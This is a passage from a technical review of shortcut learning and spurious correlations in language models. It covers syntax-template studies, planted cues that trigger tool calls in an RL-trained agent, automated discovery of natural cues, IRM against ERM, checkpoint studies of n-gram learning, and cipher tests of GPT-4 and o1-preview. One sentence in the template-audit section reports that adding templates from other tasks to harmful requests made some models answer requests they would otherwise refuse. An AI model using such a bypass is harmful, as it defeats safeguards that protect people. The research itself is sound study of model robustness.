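| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

On exact prompts, accuracy roughly halved when the template came from another domain, and the largest model lost slightly more than the smallest. The accuracy of the base versions, which had no instruction tuning, fell from above 0.9 to between 0.35 and 0.47. In-domain accuracy on antonym prompts was 0.90 to 0.93, almost the same as on exact prompts. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

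Results on the other wordings complicate that conclusion. Disfluent prompts have the same structure as the training sentences, but the models' in-domain accuracy on them was at most 0.24, so structure alone does not produce the answer. The 13B model also scored 0.84 on in-domain paraphrases, which lack the trained structure. The models seem to combine structure with the words and entities.

The antonym scores are also hard to interpret. One antonym prompt, which begins "Common ignorance suggests" and states that X rarely connects to Y, does reverse the original meaning. But the antonym prompt for the country relation states that X seems "to lack a superficial detachment" with Y, where "lack" and "detachment" roughly cancel out. Also, in every fine-tuning example, the right response was the linked entity, so fine-tuning did not train the models to reject false statements.

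It is also unclear whether the template is irrelevant. Shaib and colleagues wrote the sentences in neutral words so that the wording would not reveal the domain, which leaves the template as the main sign of which relation a sentence expresses. In one example, the 7B model received "Catalonia" in a template that had expressed the relation "instance of" (what kind of thing an entity is) in training. The model answered "province", which counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain". But "province" is reasonable given what the template meant in training.

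The experiment therefore gives good evidence that language models learn links between sentence structure and content, but weaker evidence that following those links is an error. A model trained on the same facts with randomly assigned templates would have helped to separate the two, but Shaib and colleagues did not report one.

### An audit of existing models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in models they had not trained. They took templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data, for tasks including Sentiment140 (the sentiment of short messages) and E-SNLI (a version of SNLI with explanations). They usually couldn't know which inputs a model had seen with which templates, so they sorted the pairings by performance. A pairing counted as in-domain if the model answered the input correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly.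 They then measured accuracy on the other wordings.

| Model | Sentiment140, synonym | Sentiment140, antonym | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 |

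Llama-4-Maverick was the exception on E-SNLI, where its scores barely changed. It scored much lower on antonyms than on synonyms, which is closer to the profile Shaib and colleagues describe for a model that has learned the task. They take the stable scores as a sign that it had memorised the entities, but by their criteria a model that had done so would score high on every wording. On Sentiment140, however, its antonym accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

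The sorting method weakens the whole audit because a model that gets a pairing wrong in the exact wording will often get it wrong with synonyms too, whatever the reason for the first mistake. Some gap would appear even in a model with no link between syntax and domain. Shaib and colleagues could confirm training on these data for only one of the four models, OLMo-2, and they describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative. They tested no reasoning models. They also found that adding templates from other tasks to harmful requests could make some models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

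### Cues that trigger a tool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted cues in reinforcement learning. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematical questions, which benefit from code. They used GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

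In each run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. One cue imitated a reference number from a web index, another was a tag reading "REFERENCE", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. At test time, they gave the agent mathematical questions with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. The tests used new questions from DeepMath, which was also the source of the mathematical training questions, and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

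| Cue in training | Increase in searches, DeepMath | Increase in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index reference | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| Reference tag | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |
| Answer-format instruction | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |

Adding these texts at test time raised searches by at most 1.8 points for agents trained without a cue. The increases therefore come from the planted link, not from the wording of the cues alone.

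Many of the extra searches did little harm to the answers. On GSM8K, the web-index cue raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Checking only the final answers would not have revealed the shortcut. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, though the formatting demand itself may explain part of that drop.

The reward did not discourage this behaviour. In these runs, every training question with the cue was factual. An agent that searched whenever it saw the cue could earn the same average reward as one that searched whenever a question called for facts. This is a case of underspecification, because the two policies differ only when the cue appears on a mathematical question.

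The reverse experiment found almost no effect. Yang and colleagues added code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematical questions and tested the agent on factual ones. The largest increase in Python calls, 5.2 points, came from a line that usually opens a Python script, but the same line produced increases of 4.1 and 5.3 points in agents trained without any cue.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects what the agent had learned. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematical ones stayed between 45% and 50%. But the two experiments also used different cues, so the researchers swapped the cues to tell the two explanations apart.

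| Cue | Added to factual questions, where accuracy rose | Added to mathematical questions, where accuracy stayed flat |
|---|---|---|
| Related to search | up to 39.2 points more searches | up to 2.2 points more Python calls |
| Related to code | up to 3.5 points more searches | up to 5.2 points more Python calls |

A large effect appeared only when the agent was improving at the task and the cue's meaning matched the tool. The first condition makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies rewarded responses. If training isn't making a tool more useful to the agent, a cue has little to become associated with.

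The second condition fits earlier work on fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence depends partly on how easily a pretrained model can extract it. A model that already associates web references with searching needs little training to act on that association.

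The role of competence is less certain than the role of meaning. Yang and colleagues did not vary competence directly, and they trained each condition only once. Factual and mathematical questions also differ in many ways besides the agent's competence at them. A longer run in which the agent did improve at mathematics would be a better test.

### How strong the cue has to be

In the main runs, the cue perfectly predicted the type of question. Yang and colleagues also varied the share of training questions with the cue that were factual, using the answer-format instruction.

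Their results can be compared with the earlier two-feature example, where a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time shifted the ideal predictor's log-odds by a fixed 2.20. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, prove that a cue in text also shifts the ideal predictor's log-odds by a fixed amount, provided the cue and the relevant content are independent given the label.

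The table gives this shift for each level, assuming that the two types of question are equally common.

| Share of cue-bearing questions that were factual | Shift for an ideal predictor | Increase in searches, DeepMath | Increase in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | unlimited | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 2.20 | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 1.39 | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
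| 70% | 0.85 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 0 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The ideal shift shrinks smoothly, but the agent's shortcut vanished between 80% and 70%. The exact threshold is uncertain because there was only one run per level. The agent also had little need for the cue, because the text of a question usually makes clear whether it is mathematical, and a finite shift from the cue then makes little difference. The shortcut at 80% and 90% is therefore hard to explain as the policy with the highest average reward.

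Strong cues are not always harmful. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, planting patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-optimisation methods, DPO and KTO.

In one task, correct solutions to arithmetic problems contained a common word such as "the", while the rejected solutions did not. Increasing the share of examples with this cue from 10% to 90% raised the average accuracy of the supervised models from 0.551 to 0.567, and accuracy under the other two methods changed by less than a percentage point. A model can follow this cue by writing "the" in every solution and still get the arithmetic right.

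The largest drop in accuracy came from a different manipulation, in which the preferred response to questions about a document was always "no answer". When the share of such data rose from 10% to 90%, the supervised models' accuracy fell from 0.465 to 0.108, KTO's from 0.307 to 0.200, and DPO's from 0.309 to 0.284. This manipulation was more a very narrow set of answers than a misleading cue, and Shuieh and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of problem.

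### Cues that nobody planted

Planted cues are useful only if they resemble the ones in real training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a way to find natural cues and check whether a trained model relies on them. A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation word in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input.

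A statistical test keeps only the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten. The next step checks whether the trained model gives the associated label too often to examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Finally, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits. If the trained model's probability for the associated label reliably falls by more than three percentage points, the model is considered to use the pattern.

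BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Reducing the word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of entailment by about 15 points, and removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. RoBERTa did not rely on three contradiction patterns that BERT used, although both models trained on the same data with ERM. The strength of a correlation in the data therefore doesn't alone determine whether a model will use it.

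Ravuru and Srivastava also support this point with the pattern most strongly linked to its label, which combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Neither model passed the test for using this pattern, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by an average of 7.4 points, similar to the effect for patterns that did pass. The pattern appears in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

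The method found no usable shortcuts in sentiment classification, even though words such as "awful" strongly predict the label. This is expected, because each edit has to preserve the sentiment. It therefore replaces one negative expression with another, and a model that has learned both will barely change its prediction.

CivilComments has the opposite problem. All ten patterns passed, and removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, even though insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The edits can show that a model uses a feature, but someone still has to judge whether the feature is spurious. An edit can also change more than its target, since removing word overlap means rewriting much of a sentence. In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the original label.

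These natural patterns are a benchmark for the strength of planted cues. Ravuru and Srivastava measure strength by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when a pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The ten MultiNLI patterns have odds ratios from 2.9 to 10, and eight of them are below 6. For a cue that appears on half the questions, with both types equally common, a 70% share in the tool experiment corresponds to an odds ratio of about 5.4, an 80% share to 16, and a 90% share to 81. The templates that Shaib and colleagues used were perfectly tied to their relations, so their odds ratios are infinite.

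Most planted cues are thus much stronger than most of the natural ones that *UNMASK* found, so the size of a planted effect is a poor estimate of how badly ordinary training goes wrong. But 70% is not necessarily a safe level, because a model may pick up weaker cues with more training. BERT relied on patterns with odds ratios near 3 after training on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, whereas the tool-using agent trained for 30 steps on 1,000 questions.

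### Changing only the objective

A planted-cue experiment with a single training method shows that the method can produce a shortcut, but not whether the objective or gradient descent is responsible. To test the objective's role, researchers need to change it while keeping the model and the data fixed.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted cues in three text classification datasets, using three methods on each. In the first, the label determined an inserted word. In the second, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the cue. In the third, they selected examples in which a feature happened to agree with the label. They froze the parameters of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its output.

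Each training set had two environments in which the cue had different strengths, such as 70% and 90% agreement with the label. The test set reversed the link. One classifier trained by ERM on the pooled data. The other used invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed. In its practical form, IRM minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R_e(f_\theta)+\gamma\,\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w f_\theta)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big],$$

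where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $f_\theta$ is the model's score and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the loss in one environment would change if the model became slightly more or less confident there. A cue that is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other calls for different levels of confidence, so a model that relies on it pays a penalty. A feature that is equally reliable in both does not cause one.

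When the cue reversed, IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations of cue type and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. This lower accuracy is direct evidence about the objective, because the robust classifier did worse on the distribution that ERM averages over.

Gradient descent is unlikely to explain the result, because the encoder was frozen. Only a linear classifier was trained, so the log loss is convex and has no inferior local minimum where training could get stuck. In the version with inserted words, Grunenwald and colleagues also flipped 20% of the labels, which made the core feature noisy. Even a perfect reader would then match the label only 80% of the time, the same average rate as the inserted word. DistilBERT's output is less informative than a perfect reading, so the classifier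 with the lowest average loss should rely more on the inserted word.

This is the strongest evidence from planted cues that the objective can be responsible, but it comes from a simple classifier and strong cues. IRM also has an advantage over ERM because it uses labels showing which environment each example came from. In earlier tests on natural shifts, IRM showed no consistent benefit, and Grunenwald and colleagues found that the penalty needed careful tuning when the cues had real meaning, such as actors' names.

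In the tool experiment, Yang and colleagues also changed the objective. They asked another language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. The cue then raised searches on mathematical questions by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on those questions mostly held steady or improved. The original reward had not penalised unnecessary searches, so the change gave the model a reason to avoid them. Unlike IRM, this penalty did not have to overcome an average that favoured the cue.

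It is less clear how the penalty worked. In those runs the cue never appeared on a mathematical question in training, so the penalty could only indirectly weaken the link between the cue and searching. The judge may have marked some searches on factual questions as unnecessary, or the agent may have learned to search less in general. Yang and colleagues report the penalised agents' behaviour only on mathematical questions, so it is unknown whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it.

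The original reward did not make the shortcut inevitable either, since the agent did not learn it when counterexamples made up 30% of the cue-bearing questions. Both successful changes to the objective kept the averaging, as the margin-control losses did.

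## Checkpoint studies: the order in which language models learn

The theory of gradient descent predicts that models learn frequent, strong and simple features first. A finished model is a poor test of this because it shows only the end result of training. Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters made during training, and they publish these for some open models. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test to see what the model relied on after 100, 1,000 or 100,000 steps.

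### N-gram statistics

The simplest patterns a language model could rely on are n-gram statistics, the frequencies of short token sequences in the training text. A unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency alone, so it gives "the" the same probability everywhere. A bigram model uses only the preceding token, so it would give "Francisco" a high probability after "San". A 5-gram model uses the preceding four tokens.

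A model that ignores context minimises its average log loss by predicting the unigram distribution, and a model that uses only the previous token does so by predicting the bigram distribution. Learning these distributions is therefore a reasonable way to start lowering the average loss. They become shortcuts when a model predicts a common word or phrase even though the rest of the context indicates a different one.

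Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found early evidence of such stages. They trained two LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and two transformers built like GPT-2 and BERT. At about 200 points in training, they measured how far each model's predictions were from the unigram and bigram distributions. In all four models, the predictions first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while still approaching the bigram distribution, and finally moved away from both.

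During the unigram stage, some predictions got worse than random guessing. "Lollipop" is rarer than a typical item in the vocabulary, so an LSTM that had learned only word frequencies gave it a lower probability than an untrained model would. In the theory, the loss on minority examples can similarly rise above its starting value.

Language models also learn grammar in a consistent order. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested checkpoints on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, using pairs of sentences in which only one is correct. Small models with different random seeds did well or badly on the same contrasts at the same stage of training. The choice of training text made more difference than the seed, but its effect shrank as training went on. Early checkpoints resembled a model that ignores word order. Later ones became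 more like n-gram models, and then more sensitive to sentence structure.

### Testing Pythia on artificial text

A model's predictions can resemble bigram predictions simply because both resemble real text. To address this, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the Pythia models on artificial text that contains only n-gram statistics. These models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and have public checkpoints.

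They counted single tokens and adjacent pairs in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. To make unigram text, they drew 2,049 tokens, each according to its overall frequency. For bigram text, they drew each token according to how often it follows the one before. The result has the same low-order statistics as the Pile and is otherwise as random as possible. They made 3-gram and 4-gram text in the same way from a subset of the corpus.

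The loss on unigram and bigram text fell steeply at first and reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000. By then the models' predictions had begun to depend on longer patterns, which this text doesn't contain. The loss on 3-gram text levelled off at about the same time but did not rise. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves.

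After step 1,000, the loss on unigram and bigram text fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to adjust its predictions for the rest, because the 12-billion-parameter model did about equally well at every position in a sequence early in training but did better towards the end at later checkpoints. Late in training, the loss rose again in the smaller models. They suggest that larger models have room to keep the early statistics while smaller ones partly forget them.

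The initial fall and rise show that the models move beyond the simplest statistics within about the first 1% of training. This is evidence that what a model learns first does not block all later learning. The simple statistics may still affect predictions on real text, since a model can do badly on random text and still give common words too much probability in ordinary sentences.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, reached a compatible result with a different kind of artificial text. They made copies of a dataset, each preserving the interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order. Transformers stopped improving on the low-order interactions while they were still learning the higher-order ones.

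### The same phases across architectures and sizes

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied real sentences and many more models. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models of every size and GPT-2 models trained on a different corpus. They also trained 18 small models, with six seeds for each of three architectures: a transformer, a modern recurrent network (RWKV) and a state-space model (Mamba). For each seed, the three architectures received the same text in the same order.

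The test words came from web sentences that were not in any model's training data. In every group of models, the predicted probabilities first correlated most strongly with unigram probability, and the correlations with longer n-grams, up to 5-grams, peaked later, in order of length. From step 80 onwards, the three architectures the researchers had trained in parallel agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.93.

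This makes it unlikely that the order is specific to transformers. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-token task may determine it. But all the models learned that task by gradient descent, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the training method. The RWKV and Mamba models were also small and were each trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

The study then estimated how much a word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context each contribute to a model's predictions when the other two are held fixed. Together, these simple statistics explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the predictions at the height of the unigram phase. In the largest models, they still explained at least half of it at the end of training.

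At the end of training, models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics alone would suggest, and smaller models did so more strongly. Michaelov and colleagues describe this as overweighting, but the regression does not show that it is an error. Many five-word sequences are rare or absent in the training corpus, so their counts do not reliably predict the next word, and a good predictor would then rely partly on overall word frequency. The finding does show that word frequency, which models learn early, can still influence predictions after they have learned better statistics.

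### Bigram circuits that persist

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the early statistics inside the models. They froze a model's parameters and searched for a small subset that would reproduce bigram predictions when all the others were set to zero, except those that represent the tokens and rescale the signals. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the losses of a 0.17% subset had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a real bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

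They repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of that model. The subnetwork matched the bigram distribution best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to it. Afterwards the bigram information spread out. The best subset of 500,000 parameters reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training.

Finding a bigram subnetwork is weak evidence on its own, because a search over so many parameters can also find a fairly good one in an untrained model. Removing the subnetwork is a better test. Without it, the models' language-modelling loss rose sharply and they produced text that repeated one frequent token. Removing a random subset of parameters with the same size and layout had almost no effect.

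The bigram subnetwork also overlaps with the parameters that matter most for the model's ordinary predictions. Chang and Bergen searched for a small subset of parameters that best preserved the full model's output, and the subset they found contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The finished model therefore still uses the statistics it learned early, and a training method that prevented it from learning them would probably make it worse.

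### From word frequency to wrong answers

Learning simple statistics first makes a model less robust only if those statistics slow or prevent the learning of better features, or continue to influence the model's answers afterwards. Most n-gram studies cannot show whether any of this happens, because they measure how well a model predicts the next token rather than whether it answers questions correctly.

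Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, used questions with a right answer, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training corpus of the OLMo-2 models, so a model that names the more familiar country gets this question wrong. That rule is still better than guessing, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, which makes frequency a spurious feature that nobody deliberately added to the data.

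The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on a mixture of OLMo-2's training text and artificial sentences that state the right comparison. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to test which of three rules best predicted the model's choices: pick the more frequent entity, pick the entity in a particular position in the question, or pick the correct one. The frequency rule was strongest around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The models' later behaviour depended on the share of artificial sentences.

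| Share of comparison sentences | After the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | a lasting preference for one position |
| 0.1% | a short position phase, then correct comparisons from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | correct comparisons within the first 1,000 steps |

The model failed at the two lowest shares, probably because these small models had too few examples to learn the comparison. The failure was not due to the model keeping the frequency rule, since it abandoned that rule as well. It ended up choosing by position, which cannot beat guessing because the test used both orders of every pair.

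Chan and colleagues tested the role of frequency by resampling the text so that every country appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and correct comparisons emerged earlier. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the early shortcut. It is less direct evidence that the shortcut delays the correct rule, because balancing the mentions also gives the model more text about rarely mentioned countries, which could speed up learning by itself.

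With the original, uneven frequencies, the bias never disappeared. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose training data contained no artificial sentences. However, some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes.

### Frequency or simplicity

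These results are relevant to an alternative explanation in *Position*, a 2026 paper that argues for studying how models change during training. Researchers usually attribute the learning order to a bias towards simple patterns. *Position* suggests that the bias may instead be towards patterns that are unusually common in the training data, and that simple patterns happen to be common because of nature or the way people collect data.

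N-gram studies cannot show whether models learn short patterns first because they are simpler or because they are more frequent, since short patterns are both. Every token in the corpus is evidence about unigram frequencies, while any particular five-token sequence is rare. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off again. It dropped earlier for tokens predictable from a short context than for those that need a long one, which is consistent with either explanation.

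Chan and colleagues' experiment supports the frequency explanation, since changing the frequencies changed the phase. But frequency cannot be the full explanation for neural networks in general. In the image experiments by Shah and colleagues, every training example contained both the simple and the complex features, and the networks still relied on the simple ones. If frequency determines the order, rebalancing the data should change it, whereas a bias towards simplicity would remain after rebalancing.

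### Early shortcuts in reading comprehension

An early shortcut is more likely to last in fine-tuning, where a model can nearly fit its training set. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), Lai, Zhang and colleagues studied this with questions about short passages. They built two datasets in which every question has a shortcut version and a challenging version.

In one example, the question is who was named the most influential music girl, and the passage describes Beyoncé as the most powerful female musician. The challenging version also mentions someone called Lisa, so a model has to recognise the paraphrase to choose between them. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, which lets the model answer by finding the only person's name in the passage.

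The researchers trained BERT and an older model, BiDAF, on mixtures of the two versions. Accuracy on shortcut questions rose quickly in the first few passes through the data, much faster than on challenging ones. For BiDAF on the dataset with the Beyoncé example, this rise took about 300 steps. When 90% of the training questions were shortcut versions, its score on challenging questions stayed roughly flat for the next 800 steps.

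The mixture also affected the final result. BiDAF's score on challenging test questions, which measures the overlap between its answers and the right ones, was 69% after training on challenging questions alone and 55% when shortcut versions made up 90% of the training set. The shortcut versions still contained the paraphrase, so a model could have learned from them, but the shortcut was enough to answer them. Lai and colleagues think that once a model has fitted the shortcut questions, the few unsolved ones provide too weak a signal, which is essentially gradient starvation. They inferred this from accuracy curves and did not measure the gradients.

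Some of the gap between the two versions arises because challenging questions contain a distracting answer, which makes them harder, and not because of shortcuts. Even when 90% of the training questions were challenging, the gap for BiDAF peaked at 27 points and fell only to 24. When Lai and colleagues trained BERT on each version separately, it needed about 250 steps to score 90% on the shortcut training questions and about 350 steps to do so on the challenging ones. The comparison between 69% and 55% is therefore better evidence of harm than the gap is, because it uses the same test questions and changes only the training mixture.

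### How the spurious feature slows the core one

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, separately varied how hard the spurious feature was to learn and how strongly it correlated with the label. They used small networks, mostly with two layers, and artificial or image data, so the results apply to language models only by analogy. In the main task, each input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s. The core feature is the product of a fixed set of entries, for example ten, and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of a smaller set, for example four, and equals the label with probability $\alpha$. Products of more entries are harder to learn.

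The network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one delayed learning substantially. The effect of correlation was small up to a threshold and then grew sharply.

Their theory gives the size of the slowdown just after the network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else. At that point, the best available prediction gives the wrong label a probability of $1-\alpha$ on majority examples and $\alpha$ on minority ones. As in the four-point example, each group contributes to the core feature's gradient in proportion to its share of the data times that probability:

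$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 2\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

With an uninformative spurious feature, the sum is one half. The core feature's gradient therefore shrinks to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of what it would otherwise be.

| How often the spurious feature matches the label | Core gradient that remains |
|---|---|
| 60% | 96% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |

The gradient reaches zero only if the correlation is perfect. In the experiments, the network eventually learned the core feature completely even at 99% correlation, but it received fresh examples throughout training. When Qiu and colleagues limited the amount of data, slower learning of the core feature coincided with worse robustness at the end of training. The delay therefore matters most when training stops early or data are limited.

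The two features ended up in largely separate parts of the network. Neurons that had specialised in the spurious feature stayed that way, while others gradually picked up the core feature. At high correlations, the network retained the spurious feature after learning the core one, even with a penalty on large weights. At a correlation of about 60%, the spurious feature faded.

This persistence can occur even when optimisation succeeds because, as in the four-point example, some reliance on the spurious feature lowers the average log loss at any finite core weight. At $\alpha=0.9$, the spurious contribution to the majority margin that minimises the loss is 2.20 if the network has not learned the core feature, 1.28 if the core feature contributes 2, and 1.11 if it contributes 5. As the core contribution grows without limit, the best spurious contribution under Qiu and colleagues' loss formula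 approaches 1.10, the same as in Nagarajan and colleagues' exact solution, although Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero.

A network can also learn core and spurious features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this when they built features that a network learns in stages, from simple parts to complex ones. Some robustness methods assume that a model stopped early has learned only the shortcut, so they treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority group. On the staged task, those examples matched the real minority group poorly, and giving them more weight did not improve accuracy in the worst group.

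## Tests of finished models on rare text and reworded inputs

Developers of most commercial models keep the training data, parameters and checkpoints private, so outsiders can't rerun the training or follow it step by step. But they know the general form of the training objective. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that the objective is therefore a good place to start. Researchers can work out which errors it should lead to, then look for them in the finished model.

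### Why probable answers should be easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They predicted that a model trained by autoregression, or next-token prediction, would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output}).$$

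The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the output fits the input. The other factor, the prior, measures how probable the output is as a piece of text. If a model has learned the rule perfectly, every wrong output has a likelihood of zero, so the prior doesn't affect which output is most probable. Otherwise, some wrong outputs have a small likelihood, and a strong prior can make one of them more probable than the correct output.

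One test item was a sentence in rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The correct decoding is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 gave the last word as "own". In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose, with invented figures, that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of this sentence, and that a model assigns a 1% probability to "own" being encoded as "bjy". The model then favours "own" by about ten to one. If that probability were 0.01%, it would favour "owl" by ten to one.

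For a model that has not fully learned the rule, relying on the prior lowers the average loss, because probable sentences turn up most often. But a model that had learned the rule exactly would have an even lower loss. The prediction therefore applies to models that fall short of the optimum, and the effect should shrink as they improve. McCoy and colleagues likewise claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not impossible.

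### Ciphers and other simple tasks in 2023

The researchers made three sets of sentences to vary the probability of the answer. The probable set contained 100 sentences from an online news service. For the middle set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length. For the improbable set, they shuffled the words of the middle set. They encoded all the sentences in rot-13 and told the model which cipher they had used.

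GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly and 13% of the improbable ones. Other tasks with fixed rules showed the same pattern.

| Task given to GPT-4 | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

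The "owl" sentence came from another test, in which the researchers changed one word of each news sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling. Both models gave the original, likely word more often than the correct, unlikely one. This supports the argument more strongly than the accuracies alone, because the argument predicts which wrong answer the models will give.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks. On shift ciphers, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, which are both common in explanations of ciphers. It decoded about half with rot-13, a shift of 13 that people use online to hide spoilers. On each of the other 22 shifts it scored below 3%. Given one sentence with a shift of ten, it replied with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. When a model can extract almost nothing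 from the input, its output depends mostly on its prior.

### How much of the gap remains

These scores are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering.

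The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1-preview scored 100% on joining the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% on joining the second letters, while GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

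The effect of answer probability was more persistent. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy fell from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. This 45-point gap was larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1-preview was much more accurate at both ends. It also used more tokens on improbable answers, so they were harder for it even when it got them right.

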